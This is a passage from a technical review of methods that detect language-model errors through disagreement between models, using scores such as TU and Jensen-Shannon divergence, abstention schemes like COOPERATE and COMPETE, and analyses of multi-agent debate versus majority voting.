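Two of the three largest gains, on CoQA and WMT16, rest on very little data. The researchers used only 100 questions per task, and the models answered 93–97% correctly on CoQA and 91–97% on WMT16. Each model's AUROC therefore depends on how the score ranked between three and nine wrong answers, and ranking one of them differently could change it a good deal. The paper's WMT16 results are also inconsistent. The averages above come from its model-by-model scores, but another table gives 0.315 for AU and 0.384 for TU, both worse than guessing. The HotpotQA result is more reliable because the models got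 29–42% of those questions wrong.

Pooling all models and tasks into one ranking gives a smaller gain, from 0.707 to 0.746. The benefit for abstention is also smaller than the best AUROC figures suggest. On HotpotQA, keeping the 80% of answers with the lowest TU gave 69.2% accuracy, compared with 66.2% using AU. On TruthfulQA, the same procedure was two percentage points less accurate with TU than with AU.

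The researchers also tested two commercial models, both since superseded, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. TU raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even 0.58 is not far above guessing, so neither signal would help a user much with Claude.

### Why the number of right answers matters

Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models was more useful on tasks where the sets of questions that different models answered correctly overlapped more. The AUROC of EU rose with this overlap (correlation 0.72). It was lower on tasks where accuracy would improve more if one could always pick a model that was right (correlation −0.72). Each data point is a whole task, so both correlations rest on ten points at most.

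Their explanation is that EU rises whenever answers differ in meaning, whether the cause is ignorance or a choice among good answers. A question with one right answer rules out the second cause. Models that know the capital of France all answer Paris, while models that don't know a capital can pick different cities. On such questions, low disagreement goes with knowledge. If the models have different specialities, however, one may be right while the rest guess, and the right answer gets a high uncertainty score because the other answers contradict it.

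Summaries make the distinction even less clear, because two good one-sentence summaries of the same news article can include different facts. On XSum, EU had an AUROC of 0.37 for Llama and 0.31 for Qwen, so summaries that the judge accepted tended to get higher uncertainty than those it rejected. TU still beats AU on average in the table because it helped models whose own consistency was uninformative. Mistral's AUROC rose from 0.482 with AU to 0.725 with TU, whereas Llama's fell from 0.708 to 0.693 and Qwen's from 0.819 to 0.811.

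Mathematics with written-out solutions has some of the same problems, since similarity between whole responses depends on the steps as well as the final number. On GSM8K, Llama was the most accurate of the five models, and comparing it with the others lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. Disagreement with weaker models may be a poor reason to doubt a stronger one. But this did not hold on TriviaQA, where TU still did better than AU when the reference model was Qwen2.5-32B and all the others had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

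### When to consult a second model

Xue and colleagues had already combined the two kinds of comparison. Their measure of self-disagreement is the same as AU, with similarity judged by an entailment model, and their measure of cross-model disagreement is TU with a single other model, which they call the verifier. They took a weighted average of the two:

score = (1 − λ) × AU + λ × TU

Hamidieh and colleagues' score is the case λ = 1, extended to several verifiers. Xue and colleagues found that an intermediate value of λ often worked best.

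They also tried to estimate how well any method could detect wrong answers from self-disagreement alone. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a model's answer was wrong from a matrix of the similarities between all pairs of its ten answers to the question. The best existing scores, which need no such training, nearly matched the network's AUROC. Adding similarities to a verifier's answers clearly improved the network's AUROC, even with some verifiers weaker than the model under test. Results from one trained network don't prove that no better method exists, but they fit the finding that extra samples add little.

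Comparing models costs more computation, however. With a model of 7 billion parameters and a verifier of 70 billion, Xue and colleagues put the additional cost at ten times that of sampling the smaller model. They therefore proposed a rule that calls the verifier on only some questions:

1. If self-disagreement is below a low threshold, accept the answer.
2. If it is above a high threshold, reject the answer.
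3. If it lies between the two, sample the verifier and decide by how far its answers differ from the model's.

Hamidieh and colleagues object that this approach treats consistent answers as reliable and so overlooks confident errors, which are the errors a second model is best at revealing. For example, with the song, Llama's self-disagreement was 0.183, so a rule with a low threshold of 0.2 would have accepted Elkie Brooks without consulting Mixtral.

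Xue and colleagues acknowledge that consistent answers are only likely to be right, but defend the rule as a way to use a limited budget. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions. It answers 400 almost uniformly and gets 5% of them wrong, and it answers 300 with moderate disagreement and gets 40% of them wrong. Checking the moderate group can expose up to 120 errors for 300 calls, while checking the uniform group can expose at most 20 errors for 400 calls. Those 20 errors may well be worth 400 calls if the system acts on confident answers without review, because a user who relies on self-consistency would never suspect them.

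The paper's results suggest that keeping nearly all of the verifier's benefit requires calling it on most questions. With Llama-3-70B as the verifier, calling it on every question raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the question set. To keep 70% of that gain, the rule had to call the verifier on 40–49% of the questions. To keep 95%, it had to call the verifier on 72% of Natural Questions, 78.5% of TriviaQA and 86.5% of SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. Because so few questions could be skipped without losing more of the gain, the choice between low and intermediate self-disagreement matters mainly when the number of verifier calls is tightly limited.

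The rule is also more flexible than the objection implies. It learns its thresholds from labelled questions and could set the lower one close to zero, which would send even very consistent answers to the verifier. Hamidieh and colleagues did not include the rule among their baselines, so there is no direct comparison of the two policies with the same number of calls. If the budget allows comparing models on every question, there is no need to choose between the policies.

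### Comparing whole distributions

The other main way to score disagreement starts from the groups of answers used for semantic entropy. One samples answers from all the models, groups them by meaning and records for each model the fraction of its answers in each group. This gives a probability distribution p_k for each of K models. Averaging the distributions gives the pooled distribution p̄. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is the entropy of this average minus the average of the models' entropies:

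JSD = H(p̄) − (1 / K) Σ_k H(p_k)

Yu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *CUSP*, write the same equation as a decomposition. The entropy of the pooled answers equals the models' average semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty within models, plus the JSD, which measures disagreement between them. The table gives an example with two models and two possible answers, in nats.

| One model | The other model | Pooled entropy | Average entropy | JSD |
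|---|---|---|---|---|
| always A | always B | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90% A, 10% B | 10% A, 90% B | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 50% A, 50% B | 50% A, 50% B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| always A | always A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled answers are half A and half B in the top three rows, so the pooled entropy is the same. It comes entirely from disagreement when each model is certain of a different answer, and entirely from the models' own uncertainty when both are undecided. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on more efficient ways to evaluate models, shows that the JSD of equally weighted models is also the mutual information between the model and its answer, which measures how much the answer alone reveals about which model gave it. If one model always answers A and the other always B, the answer identifies the model, but if both are equally likely to answer A or B, it reveals nothing about which model gave it.

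JSD gives one score for a whole set of models, while TU, the score of Hamidieh and colleagues, is calculated separately for each model. Suppose that three models each give the same answer every time, one of them A and the other two B. The JSD is 0.64 nats whichever model a user relies on, but TU is 1.0 for the model that answers A and 0.5 for each model that answers B. JSD therefore suits a system that pools several models, while TU suits a user who wants to check one particular model.

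EU and JSD are still closely related. When similarity is either 1 or 0, AU is the chance that two answers drawn at random from one model's samples differ, which, like entropy, measures the spread of a distribution. Averaging TU over all reference models, with each model also compared with itself, gives the chance that two answers drawn from the pooled distribution differ. The average EU is then the pooled spread minus the average spread of the individual models. JSD is the same difference, with entropy as the measure of spread.

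### How well the divergence predicts errors

Yu and colleagues tested both quantities on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They evaluated systems of three models on 600 questions from two science and university-level benchmarks, drawing ten answers from each model and using a language model to group them by meaning. For small open models of roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters, the best predictor of errors in the pooled answer was the pooled entropy divided by its maximum possible value for the number of different answers, with an AUROC of 0.764. For commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, JSD was best, with an AUROC of 0.819.

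This may be because stronger models tend to repeat their own answers, so their individual entropies provide little information and most of the useful information comes from disagreement between models. The result is also one of the few pieces of evidence that comparing models still helps with commercial systems from 2026, although it comes from image questions. The signal was much weaker in a system where three models cooperated to gather evidence over several steps. There, pooled entropy predicted failures of the whole system with an AUROC of only 0.619.

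The paper also reports an AUROC of up to 0.982 for JSD, but this measures how well JSD predicts whether the models' main answers conflict, not whether they are correct. JSD was bound to do well at this because it measures conflict.

Collaborative Entropy, a score that Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, propose for text models, adds the models' average semantic entropy to their average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the pooled distribution. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

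KL(p_k ‖ p̄) = Σ_c p_k(c) ln(p_k(c) / p̄(c))

The average of these divergences is the standard definition of JSD for several distributions, although the paper presents this term as an alternative to JSD that is more sensitive to disagreement. With equal weights, Collaborative Entropy is therefore the pooled entropy in the decomposition above.

On 200 TriviaQA questions, Collaborative Entropy had an AUROC of 0.683 with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, barely above the 0.670 for the two models' average semantic entropy. Adding Mistral-7B widened the gap, to 0.772 against 0.687. But Collaborative Entropy was no better than average semantic entropy for deciding which questions to leave unanswered. With two models, the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected was 0.174 for Collaborative Entropy and 0.176 for average semantic entropy. With three, the areas were 0.121 and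 0.123.

The rejection figures need checking. With three models, the paper reports an accuracy of 37.5% for all answers and 43.7% after the least certain 5% are discarded. Even if every discarded answer had been wrong, accuracy could have risen only to 39.5%. Two columns of the table may be swapped, but until someone corrects or repeats the experiment, the gain in AUROC is weak evidence that the score is useful.

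*Simple Yet Effective* (Kruse, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) instead uses JSD to choose which models to combine. Its method, MUSE, works on yes-or-no questions. In the simpler version, each model answers ten times, and the share of "yes" answers serves as its probability. MUSE starts with the most confident model, the one whose probability is furthest from 50%, and adds others in order of confidence. Once the group has reached a minimum size, MUSE stops when the next model would raise the divergence by more than a set tolerance. The final probability is the average over the chosen models, which can differ from question to question.

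The researchers tested four open models, three with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, with mixed results. On TruthfulQA, MUSE had an AUROC of no more than 0.59 when it could choose among all four models. Restricting the choice to the two best models raised the AUROC to 0.72, with an ECE of 0.38. The 32-billion-parameter model alone reached an AUROC of 0.73 with an ECE of 0.57 when scored by the probability of each answer. Scoring it by its sampled answers instead lowered the ECE to 0.19 but also lowered the AUROC to 0.63.

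The clinical predictions follow the same pattern. In predicting whether a patient would stay in hospital for at least three days, the simpler version of MUSE had a better AUROC than a majority vote (0.61 compared with 0.54) but a worse ECE (0.12 compared with 0.02). In predicting deaths in hospital, MUSE had an AUROC of 0.60, while one of the 7-billion-parameter models had 0.68 by itself.

MUSE's selection rule may cause part of the difficulty. A model that contradicts the most confident one raises the divergence, so MUSE may leave it out. This removes noise if the confident model is right, but can remove the only evidence of the error if it is wrong. The other scores in this section would count the disagreement as uncertainty.

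### What counts as another model

All these scores depend on which models one compares. Hamidieh and colleagues say the models should cover a range of plausible answers, should not be near-copies of each other, and should each be weighted by how credible they are. They met these conditions approximately by giving equal weight to models of similar size trained by different companies. Adding models improved TU on almost all tasks, and the largest gain usually came from going from two models to three. On TriviaQA, TU beat AU with just one additional model less than half the size of the reference model.

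Using several models takes more memory or time than using one. Running five models one after another on a single graphics processor took 392 seconds, compared with 244 seconds for ten answers from one model. Loading the models took up most of the extra time, and running them in parallel on five processors took about 78 seconds. Making the "other" models from the reference model itself would use fewer resources, and researchers have tried this in two ways.

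Hamidieh and colleagues made altered copies of a model by adding random noise to all but the strongest components of each weight matrix, so that the copies still produced sensible text. Comparing the model with these copies sometimes improved on AU, but the gains were smaller overall than from comparing it with other companies' models.

*One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) measured disagreement between quantized copies of the same model, which many people already have. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and the rounding changes some of the answers. An 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B answered 8,398 multiple-choice questions, and the researchers ran the same prompts through copies with 3 to 6 bits. They chose the best measure of disagreement on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, where its AUROC was 0.684. The entropy of the 8-bit copy's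 own answer, which requires no second copy, had an AUROC of 0.682, a difference well within the margin of error. For Qwen3-1.7B, the AUROC of disagreement was 0.001 lower than that of entropy.

The 6-bit copy that gave the best result for the smaller model changed 15.8% of the answers, so a lack of disagreement cannot be the reason. But a small disturbance to the weights is most likely to change an answer when two options have nearly equal probability, and the entropy is already high in those cases. If the model has learned a mistake firmly, a slightly rounded copy will probably repeat it. Rounding harder did not help. The 3-bit copy answered almost at random, so it contradicted the confident answers most, and JSD with that copy had an AUROC of 0.410, worse than guessing. Random noise of the same size as 4-bit rounding was about as informative as the rounding.

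Changing the question helped more than changing the weights. When the researchers shifted every answer option by one position and ran the same 8-bit copy again, disagreement between the two runs had an AUROC of 0.732. The disagreement detects answers that depend on an option's position in the list, which entropy does not measure. The extra run read about a third more data from memory than a run of the 6-bit copy.

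These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers simulated the rounding instead of using the formats used in practice. Still, their last comparison is a useful check on any disagreement score. They used uncertainty to decide which questions to pass from the 0.6-billion-parameter model to the 1.7-billion-parameter one. For the same total compute, ranking the questions by plain entropy and using the compute saved to pass on more of them worked better than doing either kind of extra run.

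## Does it help to let models question one another?

Disagreement scores compare answers that models gave without seeing one another's. Some researchers also have models review, challenge or debate one another's answers. A reviewer can find a flaw in an answer even when every model gave it, which comparing answers cannot do. Experiments show this benefit, but they also show that a model may give up a right answer after reading a persuasive argument for a wrong one.

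### Reviewing and challenging an answer

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, introduced the use of several models to decide when one of them should abstain. They proposed two methods, both of which start with a model's answer to a question. In COOPERATE, the answer goes through a review:

1. Several reviewers read the question and the answer, and each writes feedback on whether the answer is correct.
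2. A judge model reads the question, the answer and all the feedback, and chooses "true" or "false".
3. If the judge chooses "false", the system abstains.

The reviewers can be separate models, or the same model can act as all of them. In the second case, the model first writes a passage of background knowledge with a particular focus, such as facts, common sense or mathematics. It then reviews the answer with that passage in its prompt.

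COMPETE puts the answer under pressure instead:

1. Other models propose alternative answers and write a passage of supposed knowledge about each one.
2. The original model answers the question again with one of the passages in its prompt, and repeats this for every passage. The prompt allows it to ignore wrong or irrelevant information.
3. If the answer changes in a majority of cases, the system abstains.

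Suppose a model answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and is then given passages in favour of Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. The system gives that answer if the model still answers Canberra after at least two of the three passages, and abstains otherwise. COMPETE therefore measures how easily other text changes a model's answer, which is only indirectly related to whether the answer is right. A model may keep a firmly learned mistake after all three passages, or abandon a correct answer it is less certain of.

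The researchers tested these methods on Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT. They used four tasks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), Knowledge Crosswords (questions that combine several facts), Hellaswag (common sense) and detecting propaganda tactics in long news articles. They compared the methods with 11 existing ones that they adapted to decide when to abstain, including thresholds on token probability, stated confidence and self-consistency, and a probe on the model's hidden states. COOPERATE and COMPETE need no labelled questions, while most of the stronger existing methods need them for training or for choosing a threshold. This is a practical advantage when a system must answer questions on many subjects.

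Feng and colleagues report that their methods did best in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and task, though this count depends on the measure. They also report that the methods improved abstain accuracy by up to 19.3%. This appears to be a relative gain, from 0.590 to 0.704 (11.4 percentage points) for LLaMA2-70B on Hellaswag.

### Four ways to score abstention

An abstention system can do two things right, by giving a correct answer or withholding a wrong one, and two things wrong. Let A be the number of correct answers it gives and C the number of wrong answers it gives. Let B be the number of correct answers it withholds and D the number of wrong answers it withholds, with N questions in all. The paper combines these counts in four measures:

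- Reliable accuracy, A / (A + C), is the share of the given answers that are correct.
- Effective reliability, (A − C) / N, is the number of correct answers given minus the number of wrong ones, as a share of all questions.
- Abstain accuracy, (A + D) / N, is the share of questions on which the decision to answer or abstain was right.
- Abstain F1 is the harmonic mean of D / (B + D), the share of abstentions that prevented an error, and D / (C + D), the share of errors that the system withheld.

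The table gives results for ChatGPT on MMLU. The share of questions answered follows from the first two measures.

| Method | Share answered | Reliable accuracy | Effective reliability | Abstain accuracy | Abstain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPETE | 34% | 0.947 | 0.306 | 0.602 | 0.583 |
| COOPERATE, same model as reviewers | 64% | 0.841 | 0.436 | 0.726 | 0.578 |
| COOPERATE, other models as reviewers | 65% | 0.780 | 0.362 | 0.660 | 0.479 |
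| Self-consistency | 80% | 0.766 | 0.424 | 0.743 | 0.447 |
| Stated confidence | 99% | 0.694 | 0.385 | 0.690 | 0.006 |

With COMPETE, 94.7% of ChatGPT's answers were correct, but it answered only about a third of the questions. Out of 1,000 questions, these figures imply 324 correct answers and 18 wrong ones. COMPETE withheld another 278 wrong answers and 380 correct ones, which were 94% of all the wrong answers and 54% of all the correct ones. Its abstain accuracy was lower than self-consistency's 0.743. It was also lower than the roughly 0.70 that ChatGPT would have scored by answering every question, since about 70% of its answers were right.

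The self-consistency row contains a small error, because the abstain accuracy calculated from its other three figures is about 0.72, which differs from the reported value. Both the reported and calculated values are well above COMPETE's.

If abstaining does neither harm nor good, COMPETE is better than self-consistency here when a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may well be the case for medical advice but not for a trivia game.

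The way the researchers set the thresholds also favours COMPETE in reliable accuracy. For token probability and stated confidence, they chose the threshold at which the model made the fewest wrong decisions on labelled questions, which amounts to maximizing abstain accuracy. With a stricter threshold, the model would have answered fewer questions, probably with higher reliable accuracy. Each row is only one point on a risk-coverage curve. Testing whether COMPETE identifies errors better than self-consistency would require making self-consistency abstain until it also answered only 34% of the questions.

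The nine wins are in reliable accuracy. In the same table, a new method is best in seven of the 12 combinations for effective reliability, seven for abstain F1 and six for abstain accuracy. The new methods also have three chances to win each combination, because the counts include COMPETE and two versions of COOPERATE. COMPETE alone has the best reliable accuracy in six combinations.

On MMLU, COOPERATE worked better with separate models as reviewers for Mistral and LLaMA2, but for ChatGPT it did better on all four measures when ChatGPT reviewed itself. This may be because the other reviewers were weaker than ChatGPT. Hamidieh and colleagues found that comparing a strong model with weaker ones can make the strong model's uncertainty score worse.

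Feng and colleagues also scored each method's tendency to abstain and measured how well calibrated those scores were, using Mistral. They describe COOPERATE and COMPETE as among the best calibrated, but the results vary greatly by task. On MMLU, COMPETE (ECE 0.448) and COOPERATE with a single model (0.474) were the two worst calibrated of the eight methods, while stated confidence had an ECE of 0.175. On Knowledge Crosswords, COOPERATE with a single model was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.113.

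In another test, the correct response to every question was to abstain, because the question was either ambiguous or about elections held in 2023, which the researchers assumed came after the models' training data ended. COMPETE abstained most often on average, as expected, since it abstains often in general. The Mistral systems abstained less on questions about elections in Africa and Asia, so the benefit of abstention varied by region.

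The methods also need more computation. With three reviewers, COOPERATE needs at least five model calls per question, and COMPETE with three alternatives needs about ten if each step is a separate call. The researchers argue that a few 7-billion-parameter reviewers would add little to the computation needed to run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### The hidden-state probe in the comparison

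The probe did much worse than the methods based on interaction. The researchers could not apply it to ChatGPT, whose hidden states are not public, and it produced no meaningful decisions for LLaMA2 on the propaganda task. These cases make up the other seven results.

| Model and task | Reliable accuracy | Effective reliability | Abstain accuracy | Abstain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 0.449 | −0.085 | 0.420 | 0.137 |
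| Mistral-7B, Knowledge Crosswords | 0.104 | −0.788 | 0.107 | 0.009 |
| Mistral-7B, Hellaswag | 0.369 | −0.198 | 0.424 | 0.336 |
| Mistral-7B, propaganda | 0.223 | −0.510 | 0.240 | 0.084 |
| LLaMA2-70B, MMLU | 0.473 | −0.018 | 0.400 | 0.446 |
| LLaMA2-70B, Knowledge Crosswords | 0.282 | −0.265 | 0.423 | 0.466 |
| LLaMA2-70B, Hellaswag | 0.507 | 0.007 | 0.497 | 0.479 |

On MMLU, COOPERATE with separate reviewers had an abstain accuracy of 0.712 for Mistral and 0.676 for LLaMA2, compared with 0.420 and 0.400 for the probe. However, these results are poor evidence that interaction between models is better than reading activations. The reviewers and the judge all received the model's answer, but the probe received only the hidden states for the question, so it had no information about that answer.

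The probe also did worse than random abstention, which would have kept Mistral's accuracy near its overall MMLU score of about 50%. Mistral was right on only 44.9% of the questions that the probe let it answer. Overfitting or a fault in the set-up could explain the result, so it is weak evidence of how much information the activations contain.

### Copies of one model that question each other

*Rethinking LLM Uncertainty* (Feng, Htut and colleagues, 2024), by a separate group mostly at Amazon, introduces DiverseAgentEntropy, a method in which all the participants are copies of one model. The group had observed that a model may confidently give a wrong answer to a question, yet give the right answer when a different question requires the same fact. Sampling the original question again does not reveal this conflict, so the method varies the question.

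1. The system generates several questions that require the same knowledge as the original, some of them paraphrases and others from a different angle.
2. Each copy of the model, or agent, answers one of these questions, which then serves as its context for answering the original question.
3. In each round, an agent reads the question and latest answer of another agent that disagrees with it, and keeps or revises its own answer.
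4. The exchange stops when all the agents agree, when each has kept its answer for two rounds in a row, or after a fixed maximum number of rounds.

The final uncertainty score is the entropy of the agents' answers, with less weight for agents that changed their answers often. If there were R rounds and agent j changed its answer in r_j of them, its weight is

w_j = (R − r_j + 1) / Σ_k (R − r_k + 1)

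Suppose five agents interact for three rounds. Three of them answer A throughout, one switches from B to A once, and one changes its answer in every round and ends with B. The numerators of their weights are 4, 4, 4, 3 and 1, so A has a total weight of 15/16 and B has 1/16. The entropy is 0.23 nats, compared with 0.50 if all five agents counted equally. The system abstains if the entropy exceeds a threshold or if the leading answer is "I don't know".

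Feng, Htut and colleagues report a better AUROC than methods based on repeated sampling, with gains of 3.8% on PopQA (facts about less well-known subjects), 7.5% on FreshQA (facts that change over time) and 5.2% on TruthfulQA. They also give a theorem that the weighted answers converge to the model's true distribution of answers if the model knows the answer and if all but a limited number of rounds bring the agents closer to that distribution on average. The result depends mostly on the second condition, for which they present some experimental evidence.

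They also examined 50 questions whose answers the model definitely did not know. The agents failed to agree on 36%, settled on "I don't know" for 54% and agreed on a wrong answer for 10%. That last 10% is only five questions, but the score would treat those wrong answers as reliable.

DiverseAgentEntropy is a single-model signal because all its agents have the same weights. A mistake that the model repeats in every context will therefore appear in every agent. Like Khan and T's test with shifted answer options, the method finds answers that change with context. It cannot reveal a consistent mistake, even one that another company's model would not make.

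### Why voting explains most of debate's gains

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. After a set number of rounds, the system takes a majority vote. This final vote often does better than a single answer, but a vote taken before any discussion also does better, so measuring what the discussion adds requires comparing the two votes.

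*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) made this comparison on seven benchmarks with five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the average accuracy for standard debate, in which every copy reads all the others' answers.

| Model | One answer | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.721 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.769 |
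| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.620 | 0.693 | 0.676 | 0.724 |

The vote was more accurate than debate for both models and used far fewer calls. But for Qwen, the difference came entirely from simple arithmetic problems, on which the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote was still about 2.5 percentage points ahead when arithmetic was excluded.

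Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model of debate. Imagine that each agent has an urn of balls, one colour for each possible answer. To answer, it draws from the urn, so the share of balls of a colour is the probability of that answer. When the agent reads the other answers, it adds one ball for each answer it sees, whatever the arguments. Let the right answer have a share p of the S balls in the urn, and let the agent read n answers, each of which is right with probability p on average. The expected share of the right answer after the round is then

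(pS + pn) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. p can rise or fall in a single debate, but the gains and losses cancel out over many debates.

The theorem assumes that the agents count answers without judging whether the arguments for them are sound, and that each agent's p equals the average p of the agents it reads. Identical copies that all read one another satisfy the second assumption. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the five agents stayed nearly constant from round to round, as the theorem predicts.

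Voting can still raise accuracy in this model. If five agents answer independently, each with a 60% chance of being right and only one possible wrong answer, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. If each agent starts with an urn of three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, and all of them read all five answers before voting, the vote is right only 66.7% of the time. Each agent's expected accuracy is still 60%, but the agents have added the same balls to their urns, so their errors coincide more often.

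Agreement after a debate should count for less as a confidence signal than agreement between answers given separately, because the debate itself produces some of the agreement. In the example, the chance that two agents give the same answer rises from 52% to 54.4% after one round, though neither agent has become more accurate on average.

Choi and colleagues also tested a version of debate in which any agent that gave the right answer kept it for the remaining rounds. For Qwen, this raised the average accuracy after five rounds from 0.708 to 0.829, well above the vote's 0.769. This version can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the correct answers, but it shows how much accuracy debate could gain if agents never gave up right answers. Two usable versions, which steered agents towards the previous round's majority, reached at most 0.763, and they improved on ordinary debate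 largely by making it more like a vote.

Debate did better than voting in a few cases. When the researchers gave the Qwen agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored up to 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for voting.

### Giving confident answers more weight

The theorem no longer applies if right answers influence the agents more than wrong ones do. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose using confidence scores to achieve this. Each agent gives its confidence from 0 to 10 along with its answer, and in the urn model, answers given with higher confidence add more balls. The researchers prove that the expected share of the right answer then rises, provided that agents tend to be more confident when they are right.

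In the example with three right balls and two wrong ones, suppose an agent reads five answers, three of them right. The agent's share of right balls rises from 60% to 69% (9/13) if right answers count double, but falls to 50% (6/12) if wrong answers do. Confidence-weighted debate therefore needs a working confidence signal and cannot replace one. This requirement is hard for small models to meet, since they are often overconfident.

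Zhu and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning to state calibrated confidence and to use the other agents' scores. They also changed how debates begin by sampling ten answers and selecting five with as much variety as possible, so that a right answer is more likely to be among them. The share of questions with at least one right answer at the start rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama.

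With both changes, debate beat the vote on all the benchmarks. On GPQA, which was not part of the training, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 36.1% for Qwen and from 29.0% to 35.2% for Llama. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the vote used five answers from models without this training. A better control is the same debate system trained only to choose the right answer, with no reward for calibrated confidence. It scored 35.3% with Qwen and 35.0% with Llama, so the confidence reward added little on GPQA. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions also left out of the training, Llama's gain of 2.2 points over the vote did depend on that reward.

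Selecting for variety can also lower accuracy. If seven of ten answers are A and the other three are B, C and D, the selected five will be A, A, B, C and D, which removes most of the evidence for A. This helps when A is wrong but can hurt when A is right. On the full MMLU set, both models were about two points less accurate than the vote when they started from more varied answers without any training.

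### Judging the arguments

The urn model also leaves out the possibility that an agent checks an argument and finds a mistake in it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add a term for this, which they call private critique. Let δ be the extra weight that an agent's own critique gives to the right answer, beyond the weight that the answer's current share would give it. The expected share of the right answer then changes in each round by

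δ / (S + C)

where S is the total weight in the urn before the round and C is the weight that the round adds. If δ is zero, the result is the martingale again. If it is positive, the right answer gains ground, but S grows with every round, so each gain is smaller than the last unless δ also grows.

Meanwhile, the agents become more alike, which makes their vote less informative. Liu and colleagues express this as an effective number of voters, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' answers. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent ones. The two effects together could explain why debates often improve in the early rounds and then get worse, as Choi and colleagues found with Qwen and Llama agents.

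To increase δ, the researchers train a single model on its own disagreements. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, then gets two of them in a new prompt and gives a final answer after considering both. It receives a reward for correct answers at both stages. In one version, the two solutions lead to its most common and second most common answers, and they appear in random order so that the model cannot learn to choose a solution by its position.

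The researchers report that this training made debate more accurate for three Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. It also made the models better at solving problems alone, so part of the improvement in debate probably comes from better first answers. The experiments used mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. The same reward is harder to provide for questions without a checkable answer.

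### When a minority is right

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, give an exact account of what debate must do to beat a vote. They divide the questions into three groups according to the agents' first answers, and write the gain in accuracy as

gain = H × R + M × I − V × L

H is the share of questions on which at least one agent is right but the vote is wrong, and R is the fraction of these that debate corrects. M is the share on which no agent is right, and I is the fraction of these that debate still gets right. V is the share on which the vote is right, and L is the fraction of these that debate makes wrong.

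Suppose the models' vote is right on 70 of 100 questions, a minority of the models has the right answer on 12, and no model has it on 18. If debate corrects six of the 12 and solves one of the 18, it gains seven questions. But if it also changes seven of the 70 right answers to wrong ones, only 10% of them, there is no net gain. The more accurate the vote already is, the smaller the share of right answers that debate can change to wrong ones before it stops helping.

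Whether debate passes this test depends on the model. Zhao and colleagues found that, under the same procedure, interaction brought no gain for Qwen2.5-3B but a persistent gain over the vote for the newer Qwen3-4B. In experiments that kept the proposed answers fixed, adding correct evidence changed which answer the model chose. The urn model does not allow this, because it counts only answers.

They also compared debate with a vote over 20 samples, the same number of responses that four agents produce in five rounds of debate. Across eight sets of questions, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% with ordinary debate and 71.6% with the vote. Most of the difference comes from 60 questions on moral reasoning, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. On the other seven sets, debate averaged 78.3% and the vote 77.5%.

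Debate can turn right answers into wrong ones, so another option is to use it only when the first answer looks doubtful. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) built a system called LASE that does this, described in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. One agent answers first. If any token's probability falls below a threshold, or the entropy at any token is too high, a second agent challenges the answer and the first revises it. If the revision still looks uncertain, other agents help.

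On MATH-500, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 80.0% of the problems when it answered once, 74.8% after ordinary debate, 86.4% with a vote over seven answers and 87.2% with LASE. LASE used about 1,100 tokens per problem, compared with 5,200 for the vote and 11,800 for debate. The differences were smaller for GPT-4.1 mini, which solved 73.8% with either debate or the vote and 74.2% with LASE.

The savings depend on a single-model signal, because the first agent's token probabilities determine whether the agents interact. In a check on 2,000 MATH-500 answers from the two models, Yoa and colleagues found that 50.9% were right when the least probable answer token had a probability below 0.5, and 85.5% when that probability was at least 0.99. The signal is useful, but 14.5% of the most confident answers were still wrong, and LASE would have accepted any of these that also had low entropy without consulting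 another agent.

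## When is agreement between models misleading?

Models that have read one another's arguments may agree because of the discussion. But models that answer separately can also agree on a wrong answer, because they learned from similar text or because the question makes a particular mistake likely. The more often models make the same errors, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that an answer is correct.

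Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of the questions and all three are wrong on 0.2³ = 0.8%. So they agree on 52% of the questions, and their shared answer is right on 98.5% of those. If the models instead all make errors on the same questions, they always agree, and their shared answer is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single model's.

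Real models lie between these extremes. The table assumes that the three models give identical answers on a randomly chosen fraction ρ of the questions and answer independently on the rest. The correlation between any two models' errors is then also ρ.

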